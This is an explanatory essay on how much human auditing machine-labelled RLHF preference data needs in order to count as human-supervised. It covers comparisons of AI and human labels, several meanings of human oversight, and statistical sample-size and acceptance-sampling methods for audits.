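# How Much Human Auditing Keeps Machine-Labelled RLHF Under Human Supervision

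## Machine-labelled preferences and the question of auditing them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgments of which of two responses is better. Developers use it late in training, once the model can follow instructions, to instil qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as being helpful without being reckless. In the first systems, paid annotators made the judgments. Other language models now make many of them at a small fraction of the price, and people check only a sample or none at all. Whether a dataset labelled this way still counts as human-supervised depends heavily on the size of the sample, how it was chosen, and how often reviewers agree with the model's labels.

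### From one prompt to a trained policy

Suppose a user pastes in a long post about a quarrel with a flatmate and asks for a summary. The model in training, called the policy, writes two. Summary A covers the quarrel and the advice the writer wants. Summary B reads more smoothly but gives the writer an age that appears nowhere in the post. An annotator picks A. The prompt with its two responses is a preference pair, and the annotator's choice is its label. The label only ranks the two responses against each other. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he was still revising in 2026, that both responses can be wrong and the model can still learn from a sound choice between them.

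Developers then fit a reward model to many thousands of such labels. A reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, *r*, for how good the response is. The usual link between these numbers and the labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability that A beats B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

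Here *x* is the prompt and σ is the logistic function. If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted probability that an annotator picks A is σ(1), or about 73%.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels more probable. Under the formula, if A scores one point above B, a correct label for A pushes the scores apart with a weight of 0.27, while a mistaken label for B pushes them together with a weight of 0.73. Random errors in a large dataset mostly shrink the gaps between scores without reversing them. A consistent bias is worse, because if the labeller always favours the longer summary, length becomes part of the reward.

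In the last step, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. No person has to read anything at this stage. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. As Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, the reward can be rewritten in terms of the policy's own probabilities, so developers can put these probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula and train on the labels directly. In both methods, human judgment enters through the labels.

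### Constitutional AI and the first comparison with human labels

According to Lambert, the earliest documented large-scale use of machine-made data in RLHF was in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The Anthropic team wanted an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why. They first had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, and trained on the rewrites. Then they replaced the annotators who judged harm with a second model. The first model wrote two responses to a prompt designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the second read the exchange together with one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. Under one principle, it had to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The second model's probabilities for the answers "A" and "B" became the label.

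This gave 182,831 machine labels for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues combined them with 135,296 human labels for helpfulness to train one reward model, so 57% of the labels, including every label about harm, came from machines. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on earlier human labels for harm.

Bai and colleagues defended the method partly on grounds of transparency, arguing that anyone can read 16 principles but nobody can read tens of thousands of human labels and summarise what they jointly teach. That is a fair point about the instructions, but it does not show whether the labels followed them. They did test models as judges on 438 comparisons that they had written and ranked by hand, and the larger models came close to reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. This tested the judge on separate questions but did not check the labels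 used in training. They also admitted that they had picked the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and warned that scaling up supervision by machine means "further automating (and quite possibly obscuring) decision making".

Bai and colleagues had mixed human and machine labels, so they could not compare the two. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) made that comparison at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is the same training with machine labels. They took pairs that people had already labelled, had the large version of Google's PaLM 2 model label them again, and trained one small policy on each set of labels. They showed the labelling model each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because order alone could change its choice. The large model chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest version did so in 56%. Human evaluators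 then compared the trained policies with the model before reinforcement learning.

| Task | Machine labels matching the human label | Policy trained on machine labels | Policy trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 78.0% | preferred to the starting model 71% of the time | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue | 69.1% | preferred to the starting model 63% of the time | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 88% of responses harmless | 76% of responses harmless |

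On the first two tasks, the differences between the policies were not statistically significant, but this does not show that the policies were equally good. On harmlessness, the machine-labelled policy clearly outperformed the other trained policy (the starting model scored 64%). Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and evaluators tend to prefer longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the summarization figures to 59% and 61%, which are still close together.

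The first column of figures gives the agreement rate, which any audit of machine labels would report, and the experiment shows that it is hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues computed their 78% only on pairs where the original annotator was highly confident. They compared it with an earlier estimate, for the whole dataset, that human annotators agree with one another 73–77% of the time, and concluded that the machine did well in absolute terms. Confident pairs are presumably easier, so the comparison favours the machine.

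Agreement with human labels also only loosely predicted the quality of the final policy. On helpfulness, the judge disagreed with the human label in three pairs out of ten, yet the policy performed as well as the one trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues found that a summarization policy trained on labels with higher agreement beat one trained on labels with lower agreement, though they tested only two policies. Oddly, the reward model behind the better policy matched held-out human preferences less often, 74.2% against 77.9%. PaLM 2 is far weaker than the models used as judges today, so these percentages are dated, but a stronger judge would not obviously make agreement a better predictor of policy quality.

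### How developers label preferences now

AI feedback "became the default" after early arguments about whether it worked, according to Lambert in *Lecture 7* of the course that accompanies his book. Price was a major reason. Lambert estimates that a human preference costs between $1 and $10 or more, and a machine preference less than a cent.

"Default" needs qualification. In the book, Lambert calls the picture for preference data mixed: academic work finds that machine labels perform comparably, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. He says it is unknown how much of each goes into the latest models. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders therefore cannot check claims about which labels came from humans and which from machines.

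Lambert reports a rule of thumb from the early debates that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while machine labels are consistent but biased. The machine biases are fairly well known, and Xia and colleagues list preferences for long answers, for whichever answer comes first, and for answers from models similar to the judge. A reward model trained on machine labels absorbs these shared biases. Xia and colleagues argue that simply mixing a few human comparisons into a large machine-labelled set does not in general correct the bias and may even reinforce it, and they propose a debiased version of DPO instead. Their argument is compatible with a 2023 result from Lee and colleagues, in which a reward model trained on both kinds of label produced a policy no better than human labels alone did.

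People have not left the process, however. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its main title with Lambert's book, notes that many systems keep some human supervision to anchor quality. "Some" can cover a great deal, and it helps to separate three ways of dividing the work:

- People label every pair, as in the original form of RLHF.
- Machines label every pair under rules that people wrote, as Bai and colleagues did for harmlessness.
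- Machines label most pairs and people check some of them.

Only the mixed arrangement raises the question of how much checking is enough, and large examples of it are easy to find. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million of them to train a family of reward models. The first phase covered about a million pairs over eight rounds. People labelled a "gold" set, and language models, shown similar gold examples, labelled a larger "silver" set. The researchers then tested a reward model trained on the silver labels against the gold ones and used its mistakes to choose which pairs to fetch next. The second phase covered tens of millions of pairs and involved no human annotation. Pairs stayed unchanged if the best reward model so far agreed with their existing labels, and language models decided the rest.

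The first phase held 2.5% of the 40 million pairs, and people labelled only some of those. Their work still mattered. In a test on the first round, filtering new data with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which Liu and colleagues concede may be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3 over the starting model. How people worked mattered just as much. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points, less than the initial 0.6-point spread between the test's data subsets. Annotators with written guidelines, search engines and AI assistants added 3.2 points.

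This is good evidence that careful human labels improve a dataset, but much weaker evidence about the labels that no person saw. Liu and colleagues put all the pairs that originally came with human labels into the first phase and left the rest for the second. The two phases therefore hold different kinds of data, and a good agreement rate in one would not apply to the other.

### What a proposal has to fix

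A proposal that people check some of the machine labels can be tested only if it specifies an audit rate, an agreement threshold and a sampling scheme. The audit rate is the share of machine labels that a person checks. The agreement threshold is the level of agreement between people and the machine below which the developer rejects the labels or the judge. The sampling scheme is the rule that decides which pairs people check.

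A 1% audit of 100,000 machine labels requires 1,000 human labels. At Lambert's prices, those human labels cost $1,000 to $10,000, while the 100,000 machine labels cost less than $1,000. Even a 1% audit can therefore cost more than the labelling it checks, so developers will want a good reason for each percentage point they add.

The threshold is hard to set. If Lee and colleagues had required 80% agreement, they would have rejected all three of their sets of machine labels, including the harmlessness labels that produced the safest policy in the experiment. A 65% threshold would have kept all three, but it is hard to see how they could have justified either number in advance.

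The sampling scheme can strongly affect the result. The judge that scored 78% on summaries would very probably have scored lower on pairs that annotators found difficult. Some schemes also have a different purpose. *Hybrid Preferences*, from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a method for learning which pairs to send to people and which to leave to a model. This is a sensible way to get better data on a fixed budget, but people then see an unrepresentative set of pairs, so their raw agreement with the machine on those pairs is a poor estimate for the rest.

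Several parties might want a certificate that states the three numbers. Developers would like to know that the labels are sound before paying for training, and they often buy the labels from outside vendors. Lambert describes vendors who delivered what they had contracted for only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. People who use the model cannot see the labels at all. Regulators have the most reason to care in fields where errors cause harm, and even advocates of machine labelling are cautious there. Lee and colleagues wrote that in fields such as medicine, law and employment, trained human experts should remain the gold standard, because a policy can amplify the biases of the model that labelled its data. A certificate would let a hospital or an inspector distinguish a dataset that such experts had sampled properly from one they had only glanced at. No law, technical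 standard or published paper appears to set a single accepted value for the audit rate or the agreement threshold, so the term "human-supervised" currently has no fixed meaning when developers use it to advertise their data.

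## What "human-supervised" could mean

A developer who calls a machine-labelled dataset "human-supervised" might mean any of four things. In all four, a language model (the LLM judge) supplies the labels.

- Authorship: people wrote the rules that the judge applies.
- Verification: people measured how often the judge agrees with them.
- Correction: human labels changed the training data.
- Authority: people could have rejected the batch.

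Authority should mean that someone's job includes rejecting the batch if necessary, and that training would not go ahead if they rejected it. A looser definition could cover every developer, since any developer can delete its own files.

Each property can hold without the others. A team that writes careful instructions but never looks at a label has only authorship. A researcher who publishes an agreement rate for labels already used to train a model has only verification. A team that replaces its judge's labels on the 5,000 pairs the judge found hardest with paid annotators' answers, but never estimates how good the other labels are, has only correction. A manager who can cancel a batch that nobody has looked at has only authority. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that computer scientists use "human-in-the-loop" both for an annotator who labels the examples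 a learning system is least sure about and for a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring algorithm. In the terms used here, the annotator supplies correction and the manager holds authority.

### Four invented datasets

Imagine four developers, each with 100,000 machine-labelled pairs of answers to health questions.

- The rulebook dataset: doctors wrote a forty-page rulebook for the judge, and no person has read any of the labels.
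- The ignored audit: the judge got one line of instruction. People labelled a random 10% of the pairs, somebody filed the results, and training began on the planned date, as it would have done whatever the results were.
- The small audit: the judge got the same one line. People labelled a random 0.3% of the pairs, and the head of the audit team could reject the whole batch before training.
- The two-second dataset: the judge got the same one line. A person approved every label, with the machine's choice already on the screen and two seconds to click.

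| Dataset | Labels a person saw | Authorship | Verification | Correction | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook | 0% | yes | no | no | no |
| Ignored audit | 10% | barely | yes | no | no |
| Small audit | 0.3% | barely | yes, roughly | only if the batch fails | yes |
| Two-second | 100% | barely | no | hardly any | on paper |

The audit rate is a poor measure of human supervision in these rows. The ignored audit included 10,000 human labels and the small audit 300, yet only the small audit could have kept bad labels out of the model. The two-second dataset has the highest audit rate, but its reviewers spent about 56 hours on 100,000 pairs, or two seconds per pair. Most people need more than a minute to read a pair of 150-word answers.

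The rulebook dataset has a better claim to human supervision than its 0% suggests. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can oversee a system by setting its rules in advance. Its example is an AI agent that handles a researcher's correspondence, where approving each message would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Labelling 100,000 pairs is a similar case. But the paper also expects the person to inspect what the system did and revise the rules, which the rulebook developer did not do. The paper lists failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, and a good forty-page rulebook protects mainly against bad specification. Without inspection, nobody would know if the judge had ignored one of the rules.

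Writing the principles also gives people less control over the labels than it seems to, even when the judge model follows them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that the model applying the principles in Constitutional AI interprets them through what it learned from its original training text. The doctors decided that an answer should not be "falsely reassuring", but the judge model's interpretation determined which answers fit that description.

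### In the loop and on the loop

Baum and Laux explain why a person's approval of every label is a poor test of human involvement. Many people would apply that test first, and the two-second dataset would pass it. On their definition, a person is *in* the loop if the process cannot produce an output without that person's contribution, a role they compare to a gate. A person is *on* the loop if the process runs by default and the person can prevent, modify or override the output, which they compare to a switch. An established ten-level scale of automation puts the two roles next to each other. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux think this is a change of kind, although the scale treats it as one more step towards autonomy.

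They then argue that oversight proper is a switch role, and that the overseer must have systematic preparation, be in a position to monitor and intervene, and substantially reduce the risks. The two-second reviewers are gates and meet none of these conditions. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which adopts the same taxonomy, says that a gate people routinely pass provides no oversight.

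The small audit is harder to classify. The head of audit is a switch if training starts unless she objects, and a gate if it needs her signature, because Baum and Laux count any mandatory sign-off as a gate, however routine. They count batch review before release as a switch, since the reviewer can still intervene before anything takes effect. The distinction probably does not matter much here, because she could sign out of habit or leave a veto unused for years. In both versions, unlike in the ignored audit, someone can act on the result before training.

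Baum and Laux wrote about systems in operation and explicitly set aside design choices and after-the-fact audits. Applying their terms to training data means treating labelling and training together as the process being supervised. This seems a reasonable extension, though they don't make it themselves.

Lawmakers have already faced the problem of token human review. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasized human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Under the "solely" wording, adding even a token human to the process avoids the restriction. The policies that called for meaningful input treated rubber-stamping as insufficient, but none defined what would be sufficient.

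Green objects to the whole approach, arguing that people are bad at catching algorithms' mistakes and that requiring them to try makes faulty systems look respectable and shifts the blame onto the people checking them. He cites a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false facial recognition match, where the vendors and the police chief all blamed the officers who had relied on it. A similar danger in preference data is what Coyne calls "responsibility laundering", in which a developer advertises that annotators made the judgments while keeping most of the control itself. If the health assistant gives dangerous advice, the developer with two-second reviews can point to 100,000 human approvals.

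Only part of this applies to audits, because Green's evidence is mostly about people who decide a single case with the algorithm's advice in front of them, such as a judge reading a defendant's risk score. It bears directly on the two-second dataset and much less on auditors who label pairs without seeing the machine's answer. One of the more promising remedies Green lists is making people commit to a decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. His point about respectability applies to every kind of audit, though, because a certificate can also reassure people about a machine judge that nobody should have used for health questions. Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before a public body approves it.

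A high agreement rate can also mislead. Some of the guidance in Green's survey treats a reviewer who agrees with the algorithm too often as a sign that the decision is really automated, but in a label audit, frequent agreement counts as a pass. Either reading can be right. Agreement of 98% is impressive if the auditors answered blind, but if they saw the machine's choice first, they could have just accepted it without checking.

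### The argument for certification by audit

The case for letting an audit certify a dataset as human-supervised rests on three premises:

1. The audited sample represents the rest of the dataset.
2. Agreement with the auditors shows that the labels express human preferences.
3. The developer would have changed the data had agreement been low.

If all three conditions hold, people know roughly what is in the dataset, human judgment is the standard for the labels, and bad labels would not have reached training. If any one fails, readers will assume the certificate covers more than it does.

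The evidence for premise 1 is the record of how the developer drew the sample. If it shows a random draw with a known audit probability for each pair, the evidence is good, and how many pairs are enough is then a statistical question. But Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, writes that researchers commonly compare an LLM judge with experts on a convenience sample (items that were easy to obtain) and rarely justify its size.

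A check can also be unrepresentative on purpose. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had a language model label a whole dataset, trained a reward model on those labels, and ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model favoured the labelled winner. They then asked people about fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, all from the top of the ranking, where the labels were most likely to be right. This is a sensible way to find out whether the language model has misunderstood the task altogether, but a certifier learns almost nothing from it about the difficult pairs.

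Premise 2 raises the question of whose preferences the auditors express. Coyne distinguishes three jobs annotators may do. They may answer as the designers would have. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may decide on the public's behalf, like a small legislature chosen at random. Coyne calls this last role "authority", which is different from the power to reject a batch.

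For stand-ins, agreement with the designers is the right test. Coyne reports that OpenAI's researchers applied it to people when they built InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF: they set a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with their own judgments when choosing annotators. If the auditors represent a public that disagrees with itself, the same test can mislead. Suppose that in every pair 60% of people prefer one response and 40% the other. A judge that always picks the majority's choice will match a randomly chosen auditor 60% of the time. A judge that reproduces the split, picking the majority's choice in a random 60% of cases, will match only

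$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$$

of the time. The judge that reflects the population better gets the lower score. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes machine labelling as replacing the probability that a person prefers one response with a model's proxy for it, and a single agreement rate is a weak test of whether those probabilities match.

A judge's labels can also match human labels for the wrong reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, retell the case of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. Similarly, a judge that always picks the longer answer would reach 80% agreement on any sample where people preferred the longer answer 80% of the time.

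Breaking the results down by aspect of the task helps to expose uneven agreement. Kim cites a study of empathic communication that measured agreement between experts and a language model on 21 aspects of the same task. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86, so an average would be close to meaningless. A reader would also want to know how often the auditors agree with one another, which developers often leave out. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found no such figures in the methodology sections of most major RLHF papers.

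### Would a failed audit have changed anything?

Premise 3 gets the least attention of the three, perhaps because it concerns the developer more than the data. It also separates the ignored audit from the small one. The chance that an audit keeps a bad batch out of training is a product:

$$P(\text{batch stopped} \mid \text{bad}) = P(\text{audit fails} \mid \text{bad}) \times P(\text{developer acts} \mid \text{audit fails})$$

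For the ignored audit, the first factor, the chance of catching a problem, is close to 1, since 10,000 random labels will expose almost any serious problem that the auditors can see. The second factor, the chance that the finding is acted on, is zero, so the product is zero and would still be zero if the auditors checked 50% of the pairs. If the small audit catches a bad batch 80% of the time and the head of audit gets her way nine times in ten, the product is 72%. These numbers are invented, but a larger sample improves only the first factor.

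A passed audit gives no direct evidence of the second factor, because nobody had to act. Baum and Laux discuss a person who watches a process and deliberately lets it run. Letting it run doesn't change the output, but in their view it can still certify the output, because the person would have stopped a defective one. A certificate for a dataset that passed its audit therefore depends on the claim that someone would have stopped the dataset if it had failed.

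Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build their account of control on claims of this kind. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, because the person may have too little information or may influence the wrong part of the process. The system has to *track* human reasons. Baum and colleagues explain that a system tracks a reason if and only if it would behave differently were the reason different. Training does not track the ignored audit, however good the research, because it produces the same model whether the audit finds 95% agreement or 55%.

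Green finds similar confusion in a Wisconsin sentencing case. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consult a risk score, and upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score if it may only inform decisions that judges would have made without it. Likewise, there is no reason to conduct an audit that cannot change a training run.

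Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want a system's responsiveness to be demonstrable and verifiable, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Several kinds of evidence would help meet that burden.

One requirement is a dated rule, written before anyone sees the results, that sets the agreement threshold and what happens if the batch misses it. A developer that sees 74% agreement before picking a threshold will tend to find 70% reasonable. The rule also has to define what counts as a change, and drawing a fresh sample to try again does not count. If a bad batch has a 10% chance of passing one audit, a developer that draws five independent samples and keeps the best result will pass it 41% of the time.

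The timing of an audit is easy to check and matters a great deal. People who audit after training can improve the next dataset and, in principle, still hold back the model, but a refusal then costs far more because the developer has already paid for the training run. Who makes the decision also matters, because an auditor who reports to the head of the training run is in a weak position to stop it. Baum and Laux warn of conflicts of interest when the same person runs a process and oversees it, and suggest adding an independent overseer at another level of the organisation.

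A record of rejected batches would be better evidence than any of these. An unbroken record of passes may mean that the judge is good, that the threshold is low, or that nobody dares to fail a batch. To find out, the developer can take a batch on which the judge agrees with people 80% of the time, flip a random 20% of its labels, and submit it without telling the auditors. Expected agreement falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. If the threshold is 75% and the batch still reaches the training queue, premise 3 is false.

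Real projects provide only some of this evidence. Xu and colleagues said they would refine the principles in the judge's prompt if agreement on their easy pairs was low. They never saw low agreement, so the remedy remains untried. In the routine that Kim criticises, if the judge succeeds, it takes over and the researchers discard the human ratings, but Kim describes no rule for what happens if it fails. Kim is writing about the evaluation of AI systems, and practice in labelling for training may be better or worse.

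Premise 3 fails in the two-second dataset even if the developer sincerely promises to scrap the batch if approvals fall below 90%. People who have two seconds and a suggested answer will approve nearly everything, so approvals will never fall that low.

### Three views of what an audit can achieve

Some people will object that no audit sample, however large, turns machine labels into human feedback. Even if they are right, the dataset could still be human-supervised, because people often supervise work they did not do themselves. *The illusion of artificial inclusion* (2024) comes closest to defending the objection. It argues that replacing human participants with language models conflicts with representation and inclusion, because taking part is supposed to give people some power as well as produce data. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024)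 makes a related argument about behavioural research, that models can complement human participants but cannot replace them. Neither work is about audited preference labels. The objection still has force where annotators represent the public, because even a perfect prediction of people's preferences gives them no say in the outcome. It has less force where annotators stand in for a company's researchers, because the public had no say in those labels to begin with.

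On a more permissive view, auditing a sample of the labels is enough if the findings can stop training. No one seems to defend exactly this claim about preference data, but Baum and Laux provide most of the support for it. They argue that an overseer can intervene without taking part in every decision, and that reviewing a batch before release is early enough to count. They would not accept the power to veto alone, however. An overseer must also be prepared and reduce the risk substantially, so the small audit qualifies only if 300 labels are enough to reveal the problems that matter and the auditors are competent to see them. With those conditions added, this is the most convincing reading of "human-supervised". It explains why auditing 0.3% of the labels can be better supervision than auditing 10%, and it gives an inspector something to check.

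Many engineers would probably say that only the trained model's behaviour matters. Xu and colleagues judged their method partly on this basis, and report that models trained on their mixed labels beat models trained on fully human labels in later tasks. If the labels are only a means to a good model, it makes sense to test the model, especially since Lee and colleagues found that agreement only loosely predicts the quality of the policy.

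Developers should certainly do that, but somebody has to judge the model's answers. If another LLM does, we again have to ask how much humans check its judgements. If people do, they are auditing a sample of answers to questions that somebody thought to ask, at a later and more expensive stage. Good results also don't show how the developer got them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a system can perform well, and even achieve worthy goals, without being under meaningful human control. A developer who cares only about behaviour can reasonably skip the label audit, but should then publish the test results and drop the word "supervised".

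## How many labels to audit

When people audit a random sample of labels, the audit's precision depends on the number of pairs they check. The size of the dataset barely matters unless the sample takes up a large part of it. Audit rules often set a percentage, such as 5% of the dataset, which is easy to remember but a poor guide to precision.

### The margin of error

Suppose the machine's labels would match an auditor's on a share *p* of all the pairs. Each randomly drawn pair then agrees with probability *p*, like the toss of a weighted coin. About 95% of samples of *n* pairs give an agreement rate within this distance of the true one:

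$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The formula does not include the size of the dataset. At 80% agreement, 100 audits give a margin of about 8 points either way, 300 give about 4.5, and 1,000 give about 2.5. Halving the margin takes four times as many audits, because *n* is under a square root.

The formula treats the dataset as endless. In practice auditors don't check the same pair twice, so a sample that covers much of a small dataset leaves less unknown. The finite-population correction allows for this by multiplying the margin by

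$$\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

where *N* is the number of pairs in the dataset. For 300 audits of 2,000 pairs it shrinks the margin from 4.5 points to 4.2. For 300 audits of a million pairs it changes nothing that anyone would notice.

| Pairs in the dataset | Audits under a 5% rule | Margin at 80% agreement | Audits needed for ±2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 | ±7.6 points | 660 (33%) |
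| 20,000 | 1,000 | ±2.4 points | 938 (4.7%) |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | ±0.34 points | 983 (0.1%) |

With 2,000 pairs, the agreement rate measured under the 5% rule could easily be off by seven percentage points. With a million pairs, it is accurate to within a third of a point, but the human labels cost $50,000 to $500,000 at Lambert's prices. Hardly anyone needs that precision, because people disagree with one another by far more than a third of a point.

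People still use percentage rules. *RLAIF*, a set of notes on a personal website, advises developers to compare machine preferences with human labels on 5–10% of the data, and to revisit the judge's prompt or model if agreement drops below about 75%. The notes give no derivation for either number, so this is a rule of thumb. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) describes a random 5% check of an LLM judge's scores, which came to 198 outputs. That sample was a reasonable size only because there were about 4,000 outputs to draw from, since 5% of 400 would have been just 20.

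Other papers suggest a specific number of labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 30 randomly chosen human labels per condition for statistical tests that use those labels to correct the judge's bias. Thirty labels are far too few for a certificate, since the margin at 80% agreement is 14 points. *LLM_annotate* (2026) presents a tool for labelling the actions of fictional characters. By default, the tool has the user review 100 labels, then reports a score with an interval. In the paper's example, the reviewer rated 95% of the labels fully correct, with an interval of 89% to 98%.

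### Where the simple formula fails

Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, strongly discourage using the simple formula for rates near 0% or 100%. For example, *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026) reports that a held-out model, Claude Opus 5, agreed with 43 of 45 labels in a shopping dataset. The paper describes this as a consistency check, not human validation. The simple formula gives an agreement rate of 95.6% plus or minus 6 points, which extends past 100%. The Wilson interval, which always stays between 0% and 100%, runs from 85.2% to 98.8%. Klie and colleagues prefer an exact interval, calculated directly from the probabilities of sampling without replacement. This method tends to require slightly more audits than necessary.

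All these methods also assume that the audited pairs are independent, an assumption that preference data can easily violate. *COIG-P* (2025) presents a Chinese dataset of about a million machine-labelled pairs, with roughly 20 pairs for each chat question. If auditors draw 15 questions and check all 20 pairs on each, they have 300 labels, but a judge that misinterprets one question will probably mislabel many of its pairs. If the correlation between two pairs on the same question is 0.2, the standard adjustment divides the sample size by 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8. The 300 audits then give only as much information as about 62 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 4.5 points to 10. Drawing pairs at random from the whole dataset avoids most of this loss of precision.

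### Accepting or rejecting a batch

A developer deciding whether to train on a batch doesn't need to know its exact agreement rate. Acceptance sampling, which the US military first used to check equipment on delivery, gives only a yes or a no. Klie and colleagues describe how to apply it to annotation:

1. Choose an acceptable error rate, and a higher one that is unacceptable.
2. Choose two risks. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a batch at the acceptable rate, and the consumer's risk is the chance of accepting one at the unacceptable rate.
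3. Find the smallest sample size *n*, with a cut-off *c*, that keeps both risks within their limits.
4. Check *n* random labels and reject the batch if more than *c* are wrong. The rejection number is therefore *c* + 1.

In step 3, the developer starts with a cut-off of zero and looks for a sample size small enough that a good batch will usually pass but large enough that a bad batch will usually fail. If no sample size meets both conditions, the developer raises the cut-off by one and tries again.

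For preference pairs, the "errors" are disagreements with the auditor. Suppose the developer will accept 20% disagreement but not 25%, with a 5% risk of rejecting the good batch and a 10% risk of accepting the bad one. The normal approximation gives

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.20\times 0.80}+1.282\sqrt{0.25\times 0.75}}{0.25-0.20}\right)^2 \approx 588$$

or about 590 audits. The numbers 1.645 and 1.282 are how many standard errors leave 5% and 10% of a normal curve in one tail. The cut-off falls at about 22.7%, so the developer rejects the batch at 135 disagreements or more. A batch that really has 22.7% disagreement will pass about half the time, and the developer has to be content with either result. Klie and colleagues call the range between the two rates the indifference zone.

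With smaller samples, the same decision becomes much less reliable. The small audit in the earlier example used 300 labels. If the developer again limits the risk of rejecting a good batch to about 5%, the batch with 25% disagreement will pass about one time in three. With 100 labels, it will pass about 72% of the time. A wider gap between the two rates takes far fewer labels to detect. With the original risks, the developer can tell 20% disagreement from 30% by auditing only about 155 labels.

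The rule of thumb from the personal notes looks weak as an acceptance plan for a small dataset. On 2,000 pairs, a 5% sample is 100 audits. A judge that truly agrees with people 80% of the time would fall below the 75% threshold about one time in twelve, and a judge at 70% would pass about one time in six. On a million pairs, neither mistake would happen in practice, but the sample would be 50,000 audits, far more than needed.

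### Stopping early

A double sampling plan often lets auditors reach a decision without checking the full sample. They check a first sample and draw a second only if the first result is unclear. One plan that Klie and colleagues calculate is for a batch of 1,000 labels, with an acceptable error rate of 2% and an unacceptable rate of 5%. The auditors check 144 labels, accept the batch if at most 3 are wrong, and reject it if more than 9 are. Otherwise they check another 144 and reject the batch if the two samples together contain more than 9 errors.

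Sequential sampling goes further by letting the auditors accept or reject the batch after any label. In the example with 20% and 25% disagreement, they keep a running score of how much better the 25% rate explains the results than the 20% rate does. Each disagreement adds ln(0.25/0.20), or 0.223, and each agreement adds ln(0.75/0.80), or −0.065. They reject the batch if the score reaches ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89, and accept it if the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25.

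By the standard approximations, this takes about 285 audits on average if the true disagreement is 20%, and about 320 if it is 25%. The average rises to about 450 if the true disagreement is between those rates, and some batches can need more than the fixed plan's 590. Klie and colleagues recommend stopping at 590 and applying the fixed plan's cut-off. By contrast, checking results during an ordinary 590-label audit and stopping when they look good raises the risk of passing a bad batch.

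Klie and colleagues calculated that, for batches of 1,000 labels with error rates of a few per cent, acceptance sampling could cut the number of inspections by up to 50% compared with estimating the error rate. Sequential plans with a limit on their length saved the most. Klie and colleagues also simulated the plans on two older datasets with known errors, using a strict plan to separate a 1% error rate from a 3% one. In a dataset of names in news text, 6.4% of the sentences contained errors, well above the 3% rate, and the sequential plan needed 92 checks on average while the fixed plan needed 585. In a dataset of film reviews, the error rate was 2%, inside the indifference zone between the two rates, and the sequential plan saved less, needing 462 checks against 682 for the fixed plan.

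Neither dataset contains preferences, and Klie and colleagues say the methods still need to be tested in real annotation projects. Auditing fewer labels also leaves no good estimate of an accepted batch's agreement rate, so a developer who wants to publish an estimate should probably audit the full sample.

### Rare failures

A dataset can have a good agreement rate and still contain a small number of terrible labels. Suppose that in the invented health dataset of 100,000 pairs, 100 labels favour an answer recommending a dangerous dose. They would lower the agreement rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, and a random audit of 300 pairs would have a 26% chance of including any of them.

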